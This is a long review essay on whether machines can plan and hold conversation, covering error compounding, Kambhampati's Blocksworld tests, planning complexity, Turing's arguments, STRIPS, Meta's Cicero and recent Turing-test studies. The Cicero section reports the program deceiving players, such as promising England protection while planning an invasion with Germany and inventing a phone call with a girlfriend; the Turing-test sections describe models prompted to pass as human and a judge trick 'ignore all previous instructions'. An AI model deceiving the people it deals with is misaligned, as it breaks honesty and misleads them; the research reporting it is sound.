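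The error rate is not constant, because some tokens are much easier than others. A model is less likely to get "umbrella" wrong after "It looks like rain, so take an" than to get a train's departure time wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended heavily on distant context. If errors occurred only on those tokens, at a rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an error would be about 40%. But if that share stayed at 9%, the chance would still fall exponentially, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the share to shrink as texts get longer, but this is a hypothesis they have not fitted to data.

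Errors are not independent either. A model might make no errors in nine answers out of ten and get 10% of the tokens wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate would be 1%, but 90% of its answers would be correct, however long they were.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. A model might write in its trace that the last train leaves at 17:10, check the timetable in its prompt, and correct this to 17:40. The text contains an error, but the plan does not. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let *e* be the chance of leaving the track at each step and *r* the chance of getting back onto it. If *p* is the probability of being on track now, the probability after the next step is:

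p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

The value of *p* settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the model is on track about 91% of the time, however much text it generates. LeCun's formula is the special case in which *r* is zero.

Checking along the way also saves a lot of work. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the checker never makes a mistake. If the system checks only the finished work, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it checks every 100 steps and redoes only the block that failed, each of the ten blocks will take about 2.7 attempts on average, for a total of about 2,700 steps.

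Experiments can test whether real models recover from errors, and early results supported LeCun's worry. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured errors in older language models and found that the errors accumulated, because each one became part of the text that the model continued. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

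A forum debate, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, produced a stronger version of the argument that doesn't need the formula. On this version, any difference between a model and the human writers it imitates means a long output will drift into text those writers would almost never produce. The training data contain few examples of how to recover from there, so the model may go badly wrong. Another participant replied that improbable text isn't necessarily bad. The argument also works best against base models, because reinforcement learning gives a model practice at continuing its own text, including its mistakes. Models have since written valid plans of more than 1,000 steps, which would be very unlikely under the formula unless errors were extremely rare or correctable.

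Some errors in the world are permanent. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, further reasoning will not get the money back. LeCun's formula is a fair warning about a long series of such actions, but it applies equally to a human taking the same actions.

LeCun's proposed redesign is based on planning with a world model, which he described in April 2026 as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state (Brown University, 2026). A planner can use it to compare possible series of actions before taking any. That is a good description of planning, but it also fits a language model that writes down where every block would be after each imagined move. LeCun's better point is that text leaves out much of what children learn by watching objects fall and spill, which may limit which parts of the world a model trained mainly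 on text can plan for. He wants to train machines on video and other sensory data instead.

### Whether models retrieve plans or search for them

Kambhampati, who has spent much of his career on automated planning, argued that language models produce plans without planning. He called what they do "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Unlike a database, which looks up a stored record exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so it can mix pieces of many documents into something new, with no guarantee that the result is correct.

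Kambhampati divided planning into two parts. A planner needs to know which actions are available, what each requires and what each changes. It also has to combine the actions so that they don't interfere with one another. For example, locking the front door and fetching the umbrella are both sensible steps, but someone who locks the door first, with the key and umbrella still inside, can't get back in to fetch the umbrella. Kambhampati thought language models were a rich source of knowledge about actions, and that people mistook this knowledge for the ability to combine actions into a working plan. Nobody tries to carry out a general "wedding plan" line by line, so any conflicts between its steps go unnoticed.

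In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Kambhampati's test, described in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), is a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block with nothing on top of it becomes a "province". The prompt states all the rules, and the two puzzles have the same logical structure. A program that searches for a solution will therefore do equally well on both, unlike one that relies on remembered texts about blocks. GPT-4 went from solving about a third of the problems to almost none, whereas all five people who tried a renamed problem solved it.

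The result is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words. It doesn't quite show that the model retrieved whole plans, since the unfamiliar names might also have disrupted a weak ability to search. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* by telling GPT-4 how to translate the unfamiliar names back into the original ones. The model improved only slightly, which favours Kambhampati's interpretation.

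Evidence of search would be stronger if a model kept its success rate after renaming, coped with problems much larger than any it had practised on, did more work when there were more possibilities to explore, and recognised when no plan exists. The last test matters because a system that retrieves likely text will tend to produce a plausible plan anyway. Valmeekam and colleagues ran tests of this kind on o1-preview, an early model trained to write reasoning traces. It did far better than its predecessors on renamed problems, but often failed on longer ones and invented plans for impossible ones. They concluded that this new kind of model was an approximate reasoner, unlike the approximate retrievers before it.

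By September 2024, Kambhampati no longer applied the retrieval argument to all language models. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) credits models that write long traces with leading recent advances in planning. It attributes the improvement to post-training on practice problems whose answers a separate program checks, which it describes as "compiling the signal from the verifier" into the model. It objects to calling the traces reasoning, because the training rewards only the final answer. A trace may contain "wait" and "aha" without the model having reconsidered or discovered anything.

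A model's reasoning trace can look like a search even if no search produced the answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) considers two explanations of how Google's Gemini models solve block-stacking problems. The models may use the trace as working memory for a step-by-step search, or they may pick out the right path without exploring the alternatives. To test these explanations, researchers could change a step in the trace and see whether the plan changes accordingly, or look for the search inside the network.

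It is easier to tell whether a model is searching when it keeps its records outside itself. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), an agent keeps separate files for unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers. If it uses these files to choose which state to try next, it is searching in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever its trace means. Similarly, Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool use from their criticism because a request to a tool has a meaning outside the model.

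Kambhampati also doubted that models could check their own plans. His group found in 2023 that self-checking made results worse, because the models rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. He recommended pairing a language model with a reliable external checker. The group tested models that predate reasoning training, so the finding would undermine the case for error correction only if it still held for models with that training.

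### Why planning is hard for every planner

Planning has a proven limit that is unrelated to predicting words. In 1994 Tom Bylander showed that classical planning problems described by a list of true-or-false facts are PSPACE-complete, according to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011).

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow much faster. With 100 true-or-false facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to list, but a program doesn't have to store them all. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) mentions a divide-and-conquer method. To find out whether a plan of up to 1,024 steps exists, a program can try each state as a possible halfway point and check whether 512 steps are enough for each half.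 It then splits those halves in the same way, reaching single steps after ten rounds. It has to remember only about ten states at once, though it may take longer than the age of the universe.

"Complete" means that these planning problems are among the hardest in the class, since a computer can efficiently translate any PSPACE problem into one of them. A fast method for solving all of them would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem in PSPACE. Nearly all theorists think no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

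Some plans are also too long to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and sixty-four would take over 500 billion years at one move a second.

If the theorists are right, a language model that writes a trace of polynomial length cannot solve every planning problem, because it can solve only those that take polynomial time. Conventional planning programs and people working with a pencil have the same limit. All of them can still plan in practice because most problems that matter have structure that lets a planner ignore many possibilities, just as a commuter who wants to stay dry doesn't consider every possible arrangement of her belongings.

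Computational complexity does support one observation in Kambhampati's 2024 slides, that a language model takes no longer per token on an undecidable question than on a trivial one. A model that answers hard planning problems without writing out intermediate steps must therefore, at least sometimes, be guessing or relying on something it learned earlier.

### Which limits reach beyond one forward pass

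Newport's argument and LeCun's point about fixed computation describe a single forward pass. The systems people use also include a program that feeds the network's output back into it, and without that program a language model can't write a sentence. Someone could defend both arguments by saying that this loop is not part of the language model, and that any planning is done by the network and the program together. On that definition, though, the claim would no longer be about the systems people use.

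The other two arguments apply to the loop, but neither sets a principled limit on it. LeCun's formula holds for any process that never corrects its mistakes. Kambhampati's finding was about particular models, and his own group revised it when different models came out. His demand for guarantees still has merit. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, returns plans that are guaranteed to be correct under the rules it is given, whereas a language model may search at length and still confidently present a faulty plan. That is a good reason to check a language model's plans before acting on them, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan, because people also plan without being able to guarantee that their plans are correct.

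## The view that there is no limit of principle

Refuting an argument for a limit does not show that there is no limit, so people who think machines face none need positive arguments. Turing (1950) devoted much of his paper on machine thinking to answering objections, and admitted near the end that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Later writers have tried to supply some.

### Turing's replies to "never"

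Turing collected claims of the form "you will never make a machine do X". His examples include enjoying strawberries and cream, having initiative, using words properly and doing something really new. People usually gave no reason for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

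Turing traced many of these shortcomings to a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits, and a machine with so little memory can't behave in many different ways. More memory removes that limit. He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things seldom impressed the doubters, who thought that any mechanical method must be "rather base".

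The best-known objection of this kind comes from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more, but didn't show that more was impossible. He added that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies.

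Surprise doesn't fully answer Lovelace's objection, since a program that scrambles numbers can surprise everyone without being original. Turing's proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it is a better answer. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, so it would be odd to say that the machine did only what its teacher knew how to order. Lovelace's defender could reply that the results still belong to the people who trained the machine, but Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

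### The functionalist argument

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a belief or an intention is the job it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Applied to language and planning, it gives this argument:

1. People's ability to converse and plan comes from their brains and bodies, which are physical systems.
2. What matters for these abilities is how the parts work together. Their material matters only through its effect on how they work.
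3. It is possible in principle to reproduce that organisation in another material, such as silicon.
4. So a machine could converse and plan.

Descartes would deny that the brain and body are enough, since he attributed conversation to an immaterial soul. Turing answered this kind of objection on its own terms, arguing that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, and so presumably to a machine. Brain injuries like Clive Wearing's offer a less speculative reply. They can take away the ability to imagine the future, as one would expect if the brain does the imagining. A believer in souls can respond that the soul needs a working brain as a pianist needs a working piano, but must then explain why the soul couldn't use a silicon machine instead.

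Searle would deny that organisation is enough, because he thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point by imagining each person in China acting as a neuron and exchanging signals with others. Many people doubt that the nation as a whole would have a mind. *AI and Consciousness* raises the possibility that conscious experience requires biological processes that silicon chips could never replicate, although its thesis is that we don't know.

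This objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, but if a simulated commuter works out which train to catch, a real commuter can use the answer. A sequence of steps either leads to the goal or doesn't, regardless of what produced it. Anyone who accepts that Block's nation would produce the right words and plans therefore accepts that it would converse and plan, at least in its behaviour. It might still lack understanding, and foresight in the strict sense.

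Scientists who study other species already accept something like the functionalist premise. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls it the "cognition thesis", the idea that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if their parts are suitably arranged. Researchers have applied it to octopuses, bees and even slime moulds, which have no neurons. All of these are alive, though, so this doesn't show that cognition could emerge in silicon.

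Landgrebe and Smith would deny that engineers could reproduce the organisation, because they think nobody can model it mathematically. An older version of this objection is that nerve signals vary continuously, whereas a digital computer moves between separate states. Turing replied by considering a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also works with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick 3.14 a little over half the time and nearby values the rest of the time, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Likewise, a computer wouldn't need to predict exactly what a person would say in order to hold a conversation.

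Others argue for such a limit from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which show that any given machine of a certain kind must fail on some questions. Turing pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of similar limits.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, holds that AI will fall short in principle if and only if someone can show that an essential part of cognition is non-computable, meaning no algorithm can carry it out. He finds no generally accepted argument that any essential part is non-computable, though he sets conscious experience aside as a possible exception. He is right that the burden is on those who assert a limit. But a part of cognition could be non-computable even if no one ever shows that it is, so the lack of an accepted argument doesn't establish that there is no limit.

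The functionalist argument also leaves open how detailed the organisation has to be. The claim that organisation is what matters is fairly safe if organisation includes what every molecule in the brain is doing, but reproducing that much detail would be extraordinarily hard. Engineers could probably copy the broad outline, but nobody knows whether the copy could talk. The argument therefore makes the universal claim look implausible without refuting it. It also provides no direct support for language models, whose designers were not trying to copy the organisation of a brain.

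### How a search planner looks ahead

A working system is more direct evidence of what is possible, and programs have searched for plans since the 1950s. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described a program that broke a goal into subgoals. It looked for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then for an action that would reduce the difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Similarly, a commuter who wants to fetch her umbrella from the car first has to walk to the car.

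Nilsson and Fikes (1970) used the same strategy in STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes the world as a list of logical statements. For each action, it lists what must be true beforehand, what stops being true afterwards and what becomes true. It can therefore work out the result of an action before the robot carries it out.

In their example, the robot is at place *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. The robot can go from one place to another, and it can push an object if it is in the same place as the object. The successful line of search goes like this:

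1. C has to leave *c*, so the planner considers pushing it. The robot would have to be at *c*, so the planner adds a trip from *a* to *c* and updates its description of the world.
2. It adds a push that moves C from *c* to some other place, *y*. Nothing yet determines where *y* is, so the planner leaves it open. After this push, the robot and C would both be at *y*.
3. B still has to get to *k*. To push it, the robot must be at *b*, so the planner sets *y* to *b* and adds a push that moves B from *b* to *k*. It checks the resulting description and finds that the goal is met.

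The finished plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b*, and push B to *k*. The planner sends C to *b* only because the robot will need to be there for its next job, so a later need determines an earlier action before the robot has moved.

Nilsson and Fikes published this example before the program was complete, but working planners of this kind have long existed. The claim that no machine can plan is therefore false, at least for planning in the classical sense. Nobody wrote this sequence of actions into the program, and people also plan by considering what each step would make possible, so it is unfair to dismiss the process as mere search. A fairer objection is that people supplied the goal, the actions and a world in which nothing unexpected happens. The robot had no future need of its own, so STRIPS is not evidence of foresight.

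### Cicero

Meta combined a planner with a language model in Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain, Cicero's language model learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in about 40,000 online games. A separate planning module predicted what the other players would do. It assumed that each would choose a way of playing that maximised

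U = u − λD

Here *u* is how well the player can expect to do, *D* is how far the choice departs from what people tend to do in that position after that conversation, and λ sets how much such departures count. With a large λ, the module predicts typical human play, and with a small one it predicts that players will do whatever benefits them most. Cicero then chose its own moves and passed the language model an "intent", a set of moves for itself and for the player it was addressing. The model wrote a message to match the intent, and filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

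Cicero also changed its plan in response to other players' replies. In one position, playing France, it offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted that England would probably withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England refused to trust it, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. When England agreed but asked for two more withdrawals that would have left France exposed, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept its armies where they were.

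Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and no player sent a message during the games suggesting they thought it was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this after reading the transcripts. In one game Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to protect England from any such invasion, then told Germany it was ready. It had made the plan before the promise, so it hadn't changed its mind. After a ten-minute outage in another game, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues define deception by its pattern and effects, so their charge doesn't depend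 on what Cicero intended. The transcripts alone can't show whether the planner chose to mislead England or the language model wrote the kind of reassurance that human players often send.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games, this time telling people that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
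|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

So Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did, though people suspected it more. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of those the software flagged were real, and it couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance. The figures for persuasion are more reliable, and they suggest that Cicero won more by tactics than by talking. When copies of Cicero played each other, exchanging meaningful messages instead of random ones gained them at most 0.2 supply centres on average, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8.

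Cicero had an explicit plan that controlled what it wrote, which critics say chatbots lack. But its intents listed moves, and did not include what the hearer was to believe or that the hearer was to recognize Cicero's purpose, so it does not satisfy Grice's analysis. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the whole game.

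### Cappelen and Dever's case for today's models

One can reject a limit of principle and still doubt that present machines understand anything. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from everyday observations. ChatGPT, they say, understands and answers a question about the capital of France, and when asked for help with a weekend in Paris, it suggests what to do and in what order. They then argue that such abilities imply others. On their account, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions require intentions and goals.

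Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what a mind consists of, so they deny that their argument is functionalist. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, he could be innocent, but merely mentioning that possibility doesn't clear him. Similarly, they say the Chinese room shows at most that fluent answers could mislead us. On their view, a critic has to name something that understanding requires and show that ChatGPT lacks it.

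They also reject the inference, which they find in Newport's writing and elsewhere, that because ChatGPT predicts text, that is all it does. A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but people don't conclude that it is just pigment.

Cappelen and Dever think it is equally mistaken to treat poor performance as evidence that a mind is absent, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers. That is right about occasional failures, but too strong as a general rule. If success counts as evidence, some patterns of failure must count too. For example, if ChatGPT had answered "Tuesday" to every question about capitals, we would have had good evidence that it didn't understand the questions.

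Cappelen and Dever's argument depends most on its opening observation. They defend it by saying that people detect minds with a success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for something that thinks. But people built up that record when almost everything that held a conversation was human. Language models learn from human writing, so they would show many of the usual signs of a mind whether or not they had one. Cappelen and Dever reply that people soon saw through ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned responses, while long experience of current models has not dispelled the impression of a mind. That is some evidence that the models have minds, but a better imitation would also take longer to see through. Stone and Stojnić accept that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human.

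If Cappelen and Dever are right, the universal claim is already false. If they are wrong about ChatGPT, that claim gains almost nothing.

### The argument from limits that have fallen

Another argument is that machines have often done what people said they never would, so they will pass this limit too. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, predicted in 2019 that far more data would not produce a machine that could converse. Kambhampati's group gave up its general description of language models as retrievers when newer models came out. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent early critic of AI, later confined his criticism to symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and had some hopes for neural networks.

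This record is a good reason to distrust a mere feeling that some task is beyond machines. It is also evidence against any new claim that rests on a reason that has already failed. For example, someone might argue that machines can't plan because they can handle only situations their makers foresaw. The same argument was wrong about conversation, which is evidence against it here.

But the examples are a biased sample, because they include only claimed limits that machines have since passed. Some limits are permanent. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, however much computers improve. Optimists have made poor predictions too. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but Landgrebe and Smith still disputed that machines think in 2025.

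Even a perfect record wouldn't prove the general claim. Suppose that *n* supposed limits have been tested and all of them have fallen. A standard rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, which assumes that we know nothing else about them, gives the chance that the next *m* will all fall as:

P = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten successes, the chance that machines will overcome the next proposed limit is 11/12, or about 92%. The chance that they will overcome all of the next ten is only 52%, and for the next hundred it is about 10%. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that the next limit will be overcome than that there are no limits at all.

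The rule also treats supposed limits as interchangeable, although people give different reasons for them. Turing thought induction from the works and customs of mankind was unreliable unless it covered a very large part of space and time. He was criticising people who judged all machines by the clumsy ones they had seen, but his warning applies equally to anyone who judges the future of machines by their recent successes.

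## Whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's

Researchers have tested free conversation more directly than any other supposed limit, usually with some version of the Turing test. Turing started from a parlour game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This was only a forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

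In the simplest modern version of the test, a judge chats with one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. A judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine. The three-party test avoids this by having the judge chat with a person and a machine at once and decide which is which. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness.

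The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote first in each, and had five minutes to question the person and the machine about anything. The software delayed the machine's messages so that they would not arrive too fast. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

The researchers tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In a plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In a longer "persona" prompt, they also told it to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

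The fourth machine was ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. It looks for patterns in what the user types and turns them into questions, somewhat as a therapist might. Someone who typed "I'm worried about the rain" might get "How long have you been worried about the rain?" The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
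|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a control. A machine can score 50% either because it converses like a person or because the judges aren't paying attention, and the score alone doesn't show which. The same judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were evidently paying attention and the test could detect a difference.

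Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have picked it half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

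Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 15-minute chats and 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Over 396 games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over people was only marginally significant, but judges again failed to identify either language model reliably.

### A test in Finnish

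These judges were all tested in English, which dominates the models' training data. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

In 36 games run in May 2026, each judge wrote a question, and the software sent it to another participant and to GPT-5.2, then displayed both answers together. After each pair of answers, the judge said which they thought came from the human, how sure they were, and why. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

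At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This is what guessing would produce, and it contradicted the prediction Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. But with so few games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The judges' reasons are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen grouped all 178 judgements by what the judge had relied on, then scored each group by subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones and dividing by the total. Guessing would give a score of zero.

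| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Signs of being physically somewhere | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges did slightly better when they looked for a personal self. Probing the model's technical weaknesses seemed to help more, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Relying on style clearly hurt their accuracy. One judge asked what advice the two witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first for the human because it left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form, but GPT-5.2 had written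 it. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of humanity in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 wrong and six undecided.

The judges relied on style, which in earlier experiments had been the best way to catch people pretending to belong to a group.

### Imitating a particular person

A machine has much more freedom in what it says when it poses as a stranger, who could be almost anyone, than when it has to pass for somebody the judge knows. Wellyanto and colleagues devised a "Personal Imitation Game" in which the judge talks with a target and an impersonator and has to say which is the target. All three know one another.

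They first had 30 people play it without a machine. Judges identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing. Then they built a program to imitate the paper's lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has since retired. They gave it a personality test, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography, and access to an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. Before each reply, the program retrieved the 50 archive passages most similar to the current chat.

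Twenty of the author's friends took part, without knowing that a machine was involved. When the program and a friend both imitated the author, judges chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When the program competed against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The author also had to hold two of these chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

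The program tended to overdo the author's style. Friends complained of too many emojis, and one noticed that it opened a conversation with "let's gooooo", which the author saves for the end. Another said the author would have pushed back when called incompetent. In one game the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the program did not respond to the reference although it had access to the same conversation.

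The game also made impersonation easier. Wellyanto and colleagues set topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" They cite a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances.

### Tests in which people caught the machine

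Machines have also failed such tests. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit. All but one of the judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. This result doesn't contradict the later passes, because the models, prompts and time limits all differed, but it shows that a three-party test can be hard for a fluent chatbot.

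*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several models into group chats. People correctly identified the machines 64% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The models named in the results were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Segersven also helped run a test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

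### What passing shows about the old predictions

Descartes held that no machine could vary its words to reply suitably to whatever anyone says to it. The Turing test measures this only indirectly, because a suitable reply can still sound like a machine's, for example by being too polite or too well informed. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt lost most of its games, but this does not show that its replies were unsuitable. To win, though, a machine must reply suitably most of the time. Judges noticed when it didn't, and about a quarter of the reasons they gave concerned the way the conversation went, such as a witness who "kept avoiding questions". The winning models met Descartes's demand at least for the length of these chats and for the things people usually say.

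Descartes's test, however, requires a machine to answer "whatever anyone says", and judges were most accurate in games where they typed nonsense or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. But if machines do have trouble with strange remarks, Descartes's test would still expose them.

The results are clearer evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 claim that no computer could manage open-ended conversation unless the person made special allowances. The judges could raise any topic, and they were looking for mistakes rather than making allowances. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they meant longer or spoken conversations, but their argument that no mathematical model fits dialogue should apply to short typed ones too. Conversations in the 15-minute test had a median of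 22 messages, which is plenty for speakers to refer back to earlier rounds, something Landgrebe and Smith thought no model could handle.

### How serious the objections are

Giving judges 15 minutes instead of five did not allow them to identify the machines, but it may have helped slightly. With the same prompt, and with judges from the same website, LLaMa's share fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, though that could be chance. In the original games, too, judges did better against LLaMa when they talked for longer. The Finnish games were longer still, but the median judge asked only five questions, and participants were answering someone else's questions at the same time. None of these experiments lasted for days or weeks, so they don't show whether a machine could keep up a friendship by letter without being found out.

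Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better judges. In their earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), both knowledge and practice were associated with greater accuracy. What people know about these models may go out of date quickly, as the Finnish judges' faith in colloquial language suggests. Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts or pay judges for being right, and they recommend trying both. Their result therefore shows that students and paid volunteers could not reliably tell a machine from a person, but experts or judges paid for accuracy might do better.

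The dependence on prompts looks more damaging, since judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time with the persona prompt but only 36% without it. Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model.

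The Finnish test provides a better reply, because it shows that a more recent model could work out for itself what would seem human, at least when asked. Instead of writing a persona themselves, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would let a language model pass as a person. It recommended brief answers, incomplete sentences, small hesitations and some inconsistency, and advised against lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue that could have given the model away.

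The last objection is that a machine can imitate a speaker without understanding anything. Turing tests cannot refute this, and they are weak evidence of understanding because of how people judge. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern AI would never be so rude.

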